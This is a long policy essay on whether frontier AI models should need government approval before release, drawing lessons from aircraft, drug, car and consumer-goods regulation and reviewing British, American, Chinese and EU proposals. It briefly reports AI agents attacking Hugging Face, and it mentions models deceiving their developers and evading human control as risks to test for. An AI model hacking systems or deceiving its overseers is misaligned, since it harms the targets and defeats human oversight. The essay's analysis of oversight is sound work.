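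Supervision continues for as long as the aircraft flies. Makers and airlines report failures, independent investigators examine accidents, and the FAA can order repairs or ground a whole fleet. *Certified Safe*, which bases its plan for AI on this process, counts only two deaths in American commercial aviation between 2010 and 2024, with more than ten million flights a year. In January 2025 an airliner and an army helicopter collided over Washington, killing 67 people, though nobody has blamed the airliner's design. Pilot training and air traffic control account for much of the low death toll from 2010 to 2024, so we can't tell from it how much type certification contributed.

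The FAA doesn't have enough engineers to check everything itself, so it authorises some of the aircraft maker's employees to check compliance on its behalf. The company still pays these employees and controls their careers. This arrangement is decades old, and aircraft became steadily safer for most of that time.

The Boeing 737 MAX showed how aircraft certification can fail. The FAA certified the plane in 2017 as an amendment to a design it had first approved in 1967. The MAX's larger engines changed how it handled, so Boeing compensated with software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. At first, MCAS could move part of the tail by 0.6 degrees at a time. After flight tests in 2016, Boeing raised this to 2.5 degrees and let the software act at low speeds. MCAS relied on one sensor, although the plane had two.

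Key FAA officials didn't know how powerful MCAS had become. They had reviewed an earlier, weaker version, and by then the agency had delegated approval of the system to Boeing's own authorised staff. The FAA also agreed to Boeing's request to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

In October 2018 a faulty sensor set off MCAS repeatedly on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta, and all 189 people on board died. That December the FAA estimated that the fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if Boeing did not fix the software, but it let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed for much the same reason, killing 157. China grounded the plane the next day, and the FAA did so two days after that.

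Delegation was only partly to blame. Boeing admitted in a 2021 settlement that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, though a jury later acquitted one of them. Even if the FAA had done every check itself, it would still have depended on Boeing to say what had changed. But delegation made the problem worse, because the people best placed to notice it worked for a company in a hurry. In a 2016 survey of Boeing employees authorised to do checks for the FAA, 39 percent of those who replied said they had felt undue pressure. In 2020, Congress required the FAA to approve these employees individually and banned companies from interfering with their work.

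### Consumer goods: a general duty and the CE mark

The EU's General Product Safety Regulation covers consumer products that have no specific safety rules of their own. It has applied since December 2024, when it replaced an older directive, and it requires companies to sell consumers only safe products. A product is safe if it presents no risk, or only minimal and acceptable risks, in normal or reasonably foreseeable use. Foreseeable use includes some misuse, so a company that makes candles shaped like fruit has to consider that a child may bite one.

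The maker must analyse the risks and keep a technical file for ten years, but it doesn't send the file to anyone unless an authority asks. If the product follows a recognised European standard, authorities presume it is safe against the risks that the standard covers. After sale, the maker has to report serious accidents and recall dangerous goods. National authorities share warnings through a system called Safety Gate, which carried more than 4,000 alerts in 2024.

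Many products, including toys, electrical goods, machinery and medical devices, also fall under more specific EU laws and need a CE mark. The mark is the maker's own declaration that the product meets the law, not a government approval. To use it, the maker must work out which laws apply, carry out the conformity assessment they prescribe, assemble the technical file and sign a declaration of conformity. For a simple electrical appliance, the maker can do all of this alone.

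Riskier products, such as pacemakers, need an outside check by a "notified body". This is a testing organisation, often a private company, that a national government has authorised. The maker chooses and pays the notified body. The EU's AI Act uses a version of this procedure for high-risk AI systems.

For years, the French company Poly Implant Prothèse exploited the weakness of such checks by filling breast implants with cheap industrial silicone and selling them with a CE mark. TÜV Rheinland, its notified body, visited eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. It approved the company's quality system but never had the implants themselves examined. In 2017 the EU's highest court ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise inspections or test devices, although they had to be alert and act on signs of trouble. EU law has since made surprise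 visits compulsory for medical devices.

### What approval costs and what standards save

The economist Sam Peltzman made the best-known case that drug approval does more harm than good. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), he counted the drugs sold in the United States that contained a compound never marketed before. Companies introduced an average of 41.5 a year from 1951 to 1962, but only 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970.

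The number might have fallen without the 1962 law, so Peltzman estimated what would have happened otherwise. He assumed that companies want a certain total number of drugs on the market, depending mostly on how many prescriptions doctors write, and that each year they close part of the gap:

new drugs in a year = *k* × (drugs wanted − drugs already available)

Using data from 1948 to 1962, he estimated *k* at about 0.67, meaning that companies closed two-thirds of the gap each year. The model predicted about 41 new drugs a year after 1962. He attributed the whole difference between that prediction and the actual number to the law.

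Losing 25 drugs a year would do little harm if they were useless. Peltzman checked this in several ways, including with the American Medical Association's published evaluations. On a deliberately harsh reading of these, 16 of 80 drugs from 1960 to 1962 were ineffective or poor value, compared with 9 of 94 from 1964 to 1970, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. Peltzman concluded that patients had never wasted much on bad drugs and that the law had mainly deprived them of good ones. He estimated that the net loss was equivalent to a 5 to 10 percent tax on drug purchases. Seidman reports that patients saved about $100 million a year on ineffective drugs but lost $350 million to $450 million through fewer drugs, less information and weaker competition.

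These figures leave out safety, which was the reason most people supported the law. Peltzman addressed safety in a longer study by comparing the harm from an occasional disaster like thalidomide with the harm from delaying important medicines. Seidman calls that comparison "highly speculative", since nobody knows how many disasters the law has prevented.

The main criticism of Peltzman's number is that his model attributes to the law everything it can't otherwise explain. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas list other possible causes in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*. Chemists may already have found the easier drugs, or thalidomide may have made doctors and companies more cautious regardless of the law. Better science also made more tests possible, and companies might have run them without the law.

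Grabowski and colleagues compared the United States with Britain, which experienced the same scientific changes and suffered directly from thalidomide but didn't require proof of effectiveness until 1971. Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. If everything except the American law affected both countries equally, the law accounts for the remaining factor of two. Their fuller statistical models gave a similar estimate: the law raised the cost of each new drug by a factor of between 1.8 and 2.3.

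Grabowski and colleagues probably underestimated the effect, as they intended. Britain had tightened its own rules somewhat in 1963, and British companies had to satisfy the FDA to sell in America. But they had only two years of British productivity data from before the law. Their work suggests that the effect was smaller than Peltzman claimed, but still large.

Using approvals from 1977 to 2007, Stern (2017), in *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty*, compared the first company to seek approval for a new type of high-risk medical device with the next company to apply for the same type. The first company waited 7.2 months, or 34 percent, longer, which implies a wait of roughly 28 months instead of 21. Fierce Biotech's *Study* reports her estimate that the delay cost $6.7 million, on top of an average $94 million to bring such a device to market. Smaller companies made 14 percent of the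 follow-on devices but only 7 percent of the new types.

Stern found that the delay had little to do with how technically novel a device was, and that waiting times fell once the FDA published objective guidelines for that type of device. The first company seems to wait longer because the regulator is unsure what to ask for. If so, a government could speed up approval without lowering its standards by deciding sooner what evidence it wants.

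In *Regulating the Innovators*, Rogers (2023) found that after the FDA moved some types of medical device to lighter rules, companies produced more and better inventions than they did in comparable types whose rules hadn't changed. The Cato Institute's summary, which has the same title, adds that lighter rules can even improve safety and puts the possible gains at up to $55 billion a year. But the FDA chose which devices to move, and it presumably chose ones it had come to regard as fairly safe, so the result is weak evidence about removing approval requirements for products that nobody understands yet.

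Delaying a badly needed product can do great harm. Mulligan (2021), in *Peltzman Revisited*, found that the faster approval of COVID-19 vaccines in 2020 had "unprecedented net benefits" for health and the economy. He also points out that patients waiting for an approved treatment may turn to worse, unapproved ones. The vaccines still needed approval, and the companies ran trials with tens of thousands of volunteers.

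In Europe, companies have complained for years that the stricter medical device rules of 2017 hold back new products. According to *The European Medical Device Ecosystem*, the evidence for this until 2026 was mostly the companies' own statements. In one newer economic model, longer assessments can have this effect because a patent's term starts when the inventor files for it, so every extra month of assessment leaves less time to sell the device without competition.

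The best evidence of benefits comes from cars. NHTSA's *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives* estimates that federal standards prevented more than 860,000 deaths from 1968 to 2019, including about 40,000 in 2019. For comparison, about 37,000 people died on American roads in 2016.

To get these numbers, the agency measured how well each technology works in real crashes, then estimated how many more people would have died without it. Kahane describes an earlier version of the method in *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies*. The method can't give an exact count, because nobody records all the people who walk away from a crash. NHTSA concedes this in a statement that Jensen quotes on the news site FairWarning.

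*Historical Analysis of Costs and Benefits of FMVSS for Passenger Cars* (Simons, Blincoe and Kahane, 2024) estimates that the safety equipment cost about $1 trillion over the same 52 years, including the extra fuel to carry its weight. It puts the benefits at $17.3 trillion, much of which is the value placed on life and health. The benefits were still $3.7 trillion counting only avoided economic losses, such as medical bills and missed work.

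The headline figures make the regulations look somewhat better than they were. Makers had installed some of the equipment before any rule required it, and the $17.3 trillion includes those cars. Simons and colleagues attribute 63 percent of the net benefit to the requirements themselves. Drivers also became much more willing to wear seat belts, and the study leaves out the cost of the campaigns that helped persuade them. Even after large deductions for all this, the standards' benefits far exceeded their costs.

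These studies don't show that self-certification works and approval doesn't. The drug studies mostly measure the drawbacks of approval and little of the harm it prevents, while the car study measures the effect of good standards, regardless of who checks compliance. A fair comparison would need similar products under both systems. American and European cars come close, but the NHTSA estimate covers only the United States.

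### What these models take for granted

Each of these systems depends on the product having a reasonably clear purpose. The FDA approves a drug for stated conditions at a stated dose. Carmakers know that people will drive their cars on roads, and the EU's test of foreseeable use works for consumer goods such as toasters because they have few uses. A general-purpose AI model has almost no such defined purpose. It may draft a contract, advise a patient and run a company's software, and its users will find tasks that the developer never considered.

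Drugs' uses aren't quite as well defined as the comparison suggests, because American doctors may legally prescribe an approved drug for a condition the FDA never considered, and they often do. But a doctor has training, knows something about the patient and can be sued. Most people who put a chatbot to a new use do so without any such expert involved.

Regulators also need a harm they can measure. A crash-test dummy records force, and a drug trial counts heart attacks. Many of AI's possible harms are still unknown, and the tests for others are disputed, as Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) explains. It makes an exception for hacking, where the result is fairly objective because the model either exploits a software flaw or fails to. It considers tests of whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon much more contentious.

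Misuse adds a difficulty to testing AI models that drug trials mostly avoid. Side effects usually harm the person who takes the drug, so a trial with enough volunteers will find the common ones. A developer can't test for misuse this way, because it can't recruit a representative sample of the people who will later use its model to commit crimes.

Finally, a check before sale is useful only if the product stays roughly as it was when checked. A general-purpose model meets this condition only in part. Each version has fixed weights and every copy is identical, which drug manufacturers cannot guarantee for their products. But Just Security points out that the model's behaviour changes with further training, user input and the other systems it connects to. Developers also replace their models often, a problem that regulators of medical software have already faced in a milder form. Boeing changed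 one part of one aircraft after the FAA had reviewed it, and the certificate no longer covered what officials thought it covered.

Regulators in all four systems expect some checks to fail, so they rely on being able to have a product repaired or removed afterwards. That is impossible with an open-weight model once people have downloaded it.

The EU's General Product Safety Regulation requires makers to consider, where relevant, a product's "evolving, learning and predictive functionalities", but it doesn't specify how to test them.

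## The case for government approval before release

Supporters of government approval want frontier models to be regulated more like new drugs than new cars. Approval would delay some useful models, but supporters think that for the most capable ones, a delay does much less harm than a mistaken release, and that developers left alone won't weigh those harms properly.

An authority that wrongly holds a model back for two months deprives people of its benefits for that time, which can matter a great deal to someone who is ill. But if it wrongly approves an open-weight model that helps amateurs grow a dangerous virus, no later decision can undo the mistake.

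A developer's financial interests may not reflect the full damage its model could cause. Suppose, with invented numbers, that releasing a model a month early would earn its developer $500 million but carry a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $1 billion. But if the company is worth $100 billion, that is the most it can lose, so its own expected loss is about $100 million and the early release looks profitable. *Certified Safe*, the 2024 proposal modelled on aircraft certification, describes this as a market failure that probably needs direct regulation. It also cites reports that OpenAI pressed its safety team to rush a model's tests to meet a launch date.

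Developers also know more about their models than anyone else, though this alone can be an argument against approval. In 1984, the economist Steven Shavell compared liability with regulation and treated a company's better knowledge as a reason to let the company decide and make it pay for any harm. Supporters of approval can answer that much of the knowledge doesn't exist yet, because a developer has little reason to pay for a test that might stop a launch, and its competitors won't wait while it runs one. Drug companies run large trials mainly because they can't sell a new drug without them.

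The argument applies only to severe harm, and it is strongest where the harm is irreversible. It does not justify requiring a company to seek approval for a chatbot that sometimes gets tax law wrong. Most proposals are similarly limited. The Future of Life Institute's *Vision Into Action Senate AI Roadmap* (2024) proposed licences only for the most advanced general-purpose systems, whose developers would have to prove them fit for release.

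### What a developer would submit, and when

*Certified Safe* describes a hypothetical Federal AI Administration, possibly inside the US Department of Energy, that would follow a model from first plans to retirement. The process has five phases, and the developer needs the agency's agreement to move from one to the next.

In the first phase the developer reports how much computing power it plans to use. Only models above 10^26 operations go further, although the agency could include one just below the line if its design was unusual. A board of officials and independent experts then takes charge of the project. Before training starts, the developer must give the board an application with five parts:

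- a full description of the model, its training data and where the company plans to deploy it
- a timetable for training, with the computing power for each stage
- predictions of what the model will be able to do at set points during training
- the safety measures that will be in place, with some margin in case the model turns out more capable than expected
- proof that the data centres are secure enough to prevent theft of the model

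The agency can check a developer's predictions during training, because developers can save copies of a partly trained model and test them. A company that overestimates its model's abilities has to pay for safeguards it doesn't need, while one that underestimates them risks a halt in training and closer scrutiny, so companies have good reason to be accurate. However, researchers can forecast a model's overall performance much better than they can forecast a particular new skill, and that skill may be the dangerous one.

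While the model trains, the agency writes a list of requirements for the finished model, and the developer plans an experiment to show that the model meets each one. The experiments take place after training, and the agency verifies the results. If the model meets every requirement, the developer receives a permit that specifies how it may deploy the model and which precautions it must continue. The agency could still recall the model later.

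The agency can refuse to let training begin if it can't verify the predictions or if the safety and security measures aren't ready. It can refuse release if the model fails any requirement on the list. Officials don't have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe to decide on release, which makes the decision more predictable, but safety then depends on having the right list. *Certified Safe* admits that nobody yet knows how to write a complete list or design a reliable experiment for each item. It also admits that a developer might fake its results, leave out bad ones, or quietly use the model internally without permission.

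A safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a given use, would be less rigid. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) lists four parts: objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. For a model with extensive knowledge of biology, the objective might be that it barely raises a novice's chance of making a pathogen. The developer might argue that filters block the dangerous answers, and cite as evidence that hired experts tried and failed to get past them. The scope would have to be limited to copies running on the developer's own computers with the filters on. This argument could not justify publishing the model's weights, because anyone who downloaded them could remove the filters.

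### Where the comparison with drugs fails

Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who wrote a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell compared AI with drugs in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). AI resembles drugs in the way that matters most for approval, since the seller knows far more than the buyer. A patient can't tell by looking at a pill whether it will damage her liver, and a hospital can't easily tell whether an AI system it buys will leak patients' records.

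Carpenter and Ezell found four weaknesses in the comparison. A model keeps changing, and many of its possible harms are hard to list or measure. The harm can also spread well beyond the person who uses the product. One company may train a model, a second adapt it and a third sell it to the public, and it isn't obvious which of them should apply for approval.

They concluded that simply copying drug approval would work badly for frontier AI, and that governments should learn from other kinds of AI regulation and improve their tests. This is a serious objection, since it comes from someone who knows the FDA very well. But the spread of harm beyond users also supports the case for approval, because people who never use the model can't decide for themselves whether to accept the risk, as users can.

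Governments may not need good tests before they start requiring approval. The FDA gained the power to keep drugs off the market 24 years before the law required well-controlled trials. AI tests might improve in the same way once developers had to pass them to sell their models. But the FDA had thousands of drugs to learn from and could tolerate misjudging some of them. An AI agency would review only a few frontier models a year, and a single mistake could do enormous harm.

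### Proposals in Britain

Several British parliamentary committees called for stronger rules in the autumn of 2026. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked the AI minister in a House of Commons letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), whether voluntary commitments were still enough. Ten days later, in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), the Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a single AI regulator with enforcement powers.

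The fullest proposals came on 18 November in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee of the House of Commons. The committee identified ten gaps in Britain's arrangements. Five of them mostly concern what happens before release:

- Nobody has defined which harms and levels of risk are acceptable.
- The government has no legal power to get access to models.
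- No one independently verifies companies' claims about safety.
- Controls on training, containment and internal deployment are too weak.
- Developers don't have to produce evidence of safety before release.

The other five are the lack of compulsory incident reports, the lack of power to restrict or halt deployment, weak safeguards for irreversible releases, inadequate liability and redress, and poor protection for whistleblowers.

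Requiring evidence before release would achieve little unless the government also filled several of the other gaps. Officials need a level of acceptable risk to compare the evidence with, and someone outside the company has to check the evidence. If nobody has the power to stop a release when the evidence is poor, the requirement only makes companies disclose it. With all four powers, Britain would have most of what an approval system needs. The main remaining choice would be whether to let a model go on sale while officials were still undecided.

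The committee also proposed a statutory duty on AI developers to prevent harm. It thinks this duty, targeted rules for known risks, digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention may all be necessary. The duty would presumably work like the European duty to sell only safe goods. Developers wouldn't need permission, but they would break the law if they failed to act to prevent harm. The duty would also continue after release, when an approval certificate might be out of date.

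British experience shows why a power to stop a release matters. According to Westminster Brief, the MP Anneliese Dodds told the Commons that AISI's analysis before release had not prevented Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, from producing more than 3 million sexualised images. AISI couldn't have kept Grok off the market whatever its tests had found, so this is not necessarily evidence that tests don't work.

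Any British system would have limited reach because, as the committee acknowledged, American and Chinese companies develop most of the leading models outside Britain's jurisdiction. Britain could bar them from selling a model to British customers but couldn't stop them from training it, and British users could still download an open-weight model published abroad.

### Proposals in the United States

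Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an outline for American legislation on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He thinks a pause in AI development would be neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. But he also thinks progress is now too fast for safety work to keep up. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, describes what the law would require:

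- Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or deployed one internally, and would report serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test frontier models for dangers such as biological weapons, hacking and loss of control.
- Independent evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee.
- A "speed limit" would prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement. A much more capable model might have to wait before helping to build the next one, and Amodei suggests perhaps 60 to 90 days.
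- The law would also moderate how fast capabilities advanced across the industry.

The government could block a model's training, internal use or release if it found an unacceptable risk to the public. This is stricter than drug-style approval because it covers models that nobody has offered for sale, but weaker because the government would bear the burden of proof. *Certified Safe* puts that burden on the developer.

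In 2023 Republican senator Josh Hawley and Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal published a framework for licensing AI developers. Their bill of September 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, instead proposes a testing programme in the Department of Energy for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have to take part and give the department the information it asked for. A company that released a model without doing so would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

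The bill would require developers to take part in the programme before releasing a model, but they could still release one that did badly. The department would use the results to propose a permanent system, possibly including licences, to Congress. This resembles Carpenter and Ezell's advice to learn first, although a dangerous model could reach the public in the meantime.

The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee and has not become law. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, unless both chambers pass it first. Democrats will take control of both chambers that month, and Stanton reports that they plan to make AI a priority. Steven Cohen of Columbia University told him that the Trump administration would veto anything they passed.

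### China's check before release

China already runs something close to an approval system for generative AI, though for a different purpose. A company covered by the 2023 rule sends its security assessment, test questions and list of blocked keywords to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Officials review the file and test the model themselves before the national office decides whether to register it. Chinese law calls this "filing", but a company can't normally launch until the regulator accepts the filing.

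A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, has set out what the assessment should cover since November 2025. It took over most of its pass marks from a technical document of 2024:

| What the company checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, read by people | 4,000 items | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, screened by software | 10% of the data | 98% acceptable |
| Answers to test questions | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
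| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

The last mark is a good idea that other countries could copy. Without it, a company could pass the refusal test with a model that refused almost everything. In China it also stops a model from avoiding every question that mentions politics.

The standard lists 31 risks in five groups: content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial wrongs such as stealing trade secrets, violations of other people's rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive uses such as medicine. The tests therefore mostly measure what a model says in reply to questions. The list does not include help with biological weapons, skill at hacking or evasion of human control, which are the dangers that worry most Western supporters of approval. A company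 that uses a model only internally doesn't need to file.

The pass marks would also be far too low for those dangers. A service can pass with 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000. That may be tolerable for offensive remarks, but a model that gave working instructions for a pathogen even once in 1,000 attempts would be extremely dangerous.

China's experience weakens the claim that any check before release must cripple an industry. The regulator had accepted 346 services by the end of March 2025, and Chinese companies now make the best open-weight models. But companies have complained about the approval process. An employee of one Chinese AI company told the Financial Times in July 2024 that the company failed the first time for unclear reasons, had to ask its peers what the officials wanted, and passed only after months. If an American agency were equally vague, companies would soon challenge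 it in court.

### Would approval protect the largest companies?

Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry bends the rules, or the regulator, to its own advantage. Sacks had made similar arguments in September. *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reports his suggestion that a researcher's resignation from Anthropic, which drew attention to calls for reform, had been "orchestrated". In CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, he said that worry about AI was "becoming a panic". Biden and Sacks both made developers responsible for safety, but Sacks sees much less need for the government to check.

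Some critics who want regulation share his suspicion. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, calls Trump a fool for saying no regulation is needed, but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it. Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) suggests the companies may want rules to block new competitors.

*David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) reports that Sacks also asked why companies need the government's permission to slow down. They don't, and Anthropic has slowed down a little. Amodei says it now waits 14 days before letting a new model do research that would improve later ones, and that it postponed training its next model from November to January. He replies to Sacks that one company's caution doesn't protect the public if a competitor carries on. That is a sound argument for a common rule, though it would be more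 persuasive if Anthropic's wait were closer to the 60 to 90 days he suggests for everyone.

Supporters usually answer the fear of regulatory capture by arguing that only companies training enormous models would need approval. When *Certified Safe* appeared, the leading models cost more than $100 million to train, and none had reached the paper's threshold for requiring approval. A start-up building an app, or even a modest model, would not need it.

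This reply will become weaker over time. *Certified Safe* points out that a small model from late 2023, with 7 billion parameters, outperformed the best model of 2021, which had 280 billion. If smaller models gain dangerous abilities in the same way, the government will have to allow some dangerous models to be released without approval or lower the threshold. Lowering it would extend the requirement to smaller companies, for whom lawyers and months of delay are a much heavier burden.

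Approval might benefit large companies even if nobody corrupted the regulator. In *Protection without Capture* (2004), Carpenter used a mathematical model to show that an honest agency can favour established companies simply because it has learned more about them. So evidence that approval helps Anthropic or OpenAI wouldn't prove Sacks right about their motives, though their competitors would still be at a disadvantage.

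The details of a law matter more than its supporters' motives. Amodei would let licensed private organisations run the compulsory tests. If developers could choose and pay their testers, this would have the same weakness that Europe's notified bodies showed with breast implants. An agency that assigned the testers and charged every developer a fee would avoid much of that problem.

### Who would read the applications?

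An approval agency needs people who understand frontier models well enough to spot a weak argument, and most of them work for the developers, at salaries no government pays. *Certified Safe* replies that the agency would have few applications to review, because the threshold excludes most models, and could bring in independent experts for difficult ones. This seems plausible as an answer to how many staff the agency would need, but less so to how skilled they must be, since a single application might involve hundreds of experiments on a system unlike any before it.

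AISI is the best evidence that a government can hire such people. The Commons business committee calls it an internationally recognised centre of expertise, but also says that its access to talent needs protection. AISI can offer more attractive work than a regulator could, because its researchers can choose interesting problems and publish their findings, while a licensing official spends more time on files and deadlines.

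Experts who do join the government may later leave for the industry, or try to work for both. Onwurah complained in her letter that Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, had taken a global lobbying role at Anthropic while still chairing ARIA, a public agency that funds research. She called this "a clear conflict of interest". Barring experts from joining a developer for a year or two after they leave the government would help, but it would make government jobs harder to fill.

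Fees from developers could pay for better salaries at an AI agency. Since 1992, drug companies have paid the FDA to review their applications, which has let it hire more reviewers and decide faster. Critics say the fees make the FDA too eager to please the companies. An AI agency would have perhaps five large developers to charge, so it would depend heavily on each of them.

### Would the US Constitution allow it?

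The First Amendment protects freedom of speech, and American courts are especially hostile to "prior restraints", which block speech before it occurs. A rule requiring developers to get permission before publishing a model could look like a prior restraint. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) argues that courts would probably still uphold such a rule.

The closest precedent concerns Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wrote an encryption program in the 1990s. The government treated encryption software as a weapon and required a licence to export it, which in effect restricted publication. Bernstein sued, and a federal court agreed that his code was speech. An appeals panel also ruled for him, but it distinguished source code, which people can read, from object code, which only instructs a machine. The panel's decision doesn't bind later courts, and the case never reached the Supreme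 Court.

Mark and Scher expect a model's weights to receive little or no protection as speech, because the weights are billions of numbers that nobody can read as an argument or an idea. They think the algorithms used to build a model probably are protected, as is the text people produce with it. A law that made AI research secret would therefore be much harder to defend than one that controlled the release of finished models, because the government would have to show that publishing the research threatened direct, immediate and irreparable harm.

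If courts did treat a model as speech, they might shift the burden of proof from the developer to the government. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court ruled that a censor who wanted to deny a film a licence had to go to court promptly and prove that the film was unprotected. Applied to AI, that rule would defeat the main purpose of approval, which is to keep a model off the market when the evidence is unclear. The Court has since been more lenient towards permits that do not depend on the content of speech, such as those for large events in a park.

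Whether the law survives a constitutional challenge could therefore depend on what the agency tests. A test of whether a model can break into a computer network concerns what the model does. A test of dangerous biological knowledge would be harder to defend, because the harm comes from information that the model gives to a person. A rule that, like China's standard, scored models on whether their answers were politically acceptable would almost certainly be unconstitutional.

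Congress would also have to pass a law. The Supreme Court won't let an agency claim sweeping new powers over the economy from vague wording in an old statute, so a president probably couldn't create a general licensing system alone. Developers would be entitled to a fair procedure, including reasons for a refusal and a chance to challenge it, but Mark and Scher consider that a minor obstacle. They worry more about how long it takes to write regulations. An agency usually has to publish a draft, invite comments and answer them before a rule takes effect, which often takes more than a year. By then developers may have replaced the models the rule was written for.

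## The case for self-assessment under public rules

Supporters of self-assessment would avoid the problem of slow regulations by letting developers choose their own tests and using the law to govern how they report them. A developer would write down how it decides whether a model is too dangerous to release, apply that method before each release, publish or file the results, and face a penalty if it lied. California has had a law like this since January 2026. New York's takes effect in January 2027, and the European Union has a stricter version.

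The main argument is that developers know their models best and can test them fastest. Developers can test a model during training, try a version without safety filters, and start a new test the day someone notices something odd. Outside testers usually see a nearly finished model for a short time, with whatever access the developer allows. When a test finds a problem, the developer's engineers are the people who can fix it.

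Rules that prescribe particular tests also go out of date. A list of tests written in early 2023 would probably have focused on what chatbots say, and could easily have missed agents that break into other companies' computers. This is why AEI would start with compulsory transparency.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) called the approach "trust but verify". Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trust but Verify* that the government trusts companies to design their own safety practices because they have much of the expertise, and public bodies then check the companies' claims. The reports should also ease the evidence dilemma, since legislators will know more when they next change the law.

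American securities law works similarly. A company that sells shares to the public must describe its business and its risks, and investors can sue it for false statements, but no federal official decides whether the shares are a good buy. But an investor who dislikes what she reads can decline to buy. Someone who might die in an epidemic caused with a model's help can't opt out of that risk, so disclosure protects him only if a regulator, a court or the company's own staff act on it.

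### From promises to a reporting duty

On 21 July 2023, less than four months after Biden said companies must make sure their products are safe, seven AI companies made eight commitments at the White House. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI promised to test their systems before release, partly with outside experts, for dangers including biological weapons and hacking. They also promised to protect unreleased model weights from theft and to publish what their models could and couldn't do. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in 2024.

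The companies' promise to test covered only models more powerful than the best then available. It had no pass mark or penalty, and the companies meant it to last until regulation replaced it.

Biden's executive order of October 2023 added a legal duty to report training and test results for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Their developers also had to describe their security measures to the Commerce Department. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president direct industry for national defence. *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* (Boak, 2024) quotes Ben Buchanan, a White House adviser, as saying that the government wanted "to know AI systems are safe before they're released to the public".

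The order could not have given the government that knowledge. As Boak noted, companies did not yet have to follow a common standard for the tests. They had to report the results of whatever tests they ran, but the order gave the Commerce Department no power to stop a release if the results were bad. The department proposed a rule for quarterly reports in September 2024 but had not finished it when Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

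### Three laws compared

California and New York have since made some of the 2023 promises compulsory, and the EU had already legislated.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU, AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10^26 operations | The same | Usually those trained with more than 10^25 operations |
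| Due by release | A public report, with risk assessments from large developers | The same, and large developers must have registered | Tests and steps to reduce serious risks |
| Severe harm | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident | The same | Large-scale harm to health, safety, security, rights or society |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
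| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), SB 53 requires every frontier developer to publish a short report by the time it releases a model, with details such as the supported languages and intended uses. Only developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and summarise their risk assessments. A small company with a very capable model therefore must disclose little, and it faces no fine under the act if it discloses nothing, because the fines apply only to the large developers.

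The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the developer decides that a model is dangerous, what safeguards it then adds and how it uses outside testers. The act doesn't specify what the answers should be. A developer can set its danger threshold very high and still comply, as long as it follows its own framework. A company that makes detailed promises is therefore more likely to break the law than one that makes vague ones. A developer can also weaken its framework, provided it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

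The ban on false statements is stricter. A developer may not materially mislead the public about catastrophic risk or how it manages that risk, unless it speaks in good faith and on reasonable grounds.

SB 53 also protects employees who work on these risks if they report serious dangers or violations. If a company fires one of them and she shows that her report contributed to the decision, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired her anyway. Here the act does put a burden of proof on developers, and this protection may do more to keep them honest than the fines do.

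OpenAI's agents exposed a gap in SB 53 when they attacked Hugging Face. The act requires developers to report an incident only if it involves death or injury, catastrophic harm, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially increases the risk of catastrophe. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state put the attack below this threshold. Scott Wiener, the legislator who wrote the act, thinks Governor Gavin Newsom should not have vetoed Wiener's stricter 2024 bill. SB 53 is meant to give the government early warning, but the government will miss a lot if developers need not report attacks like this one.

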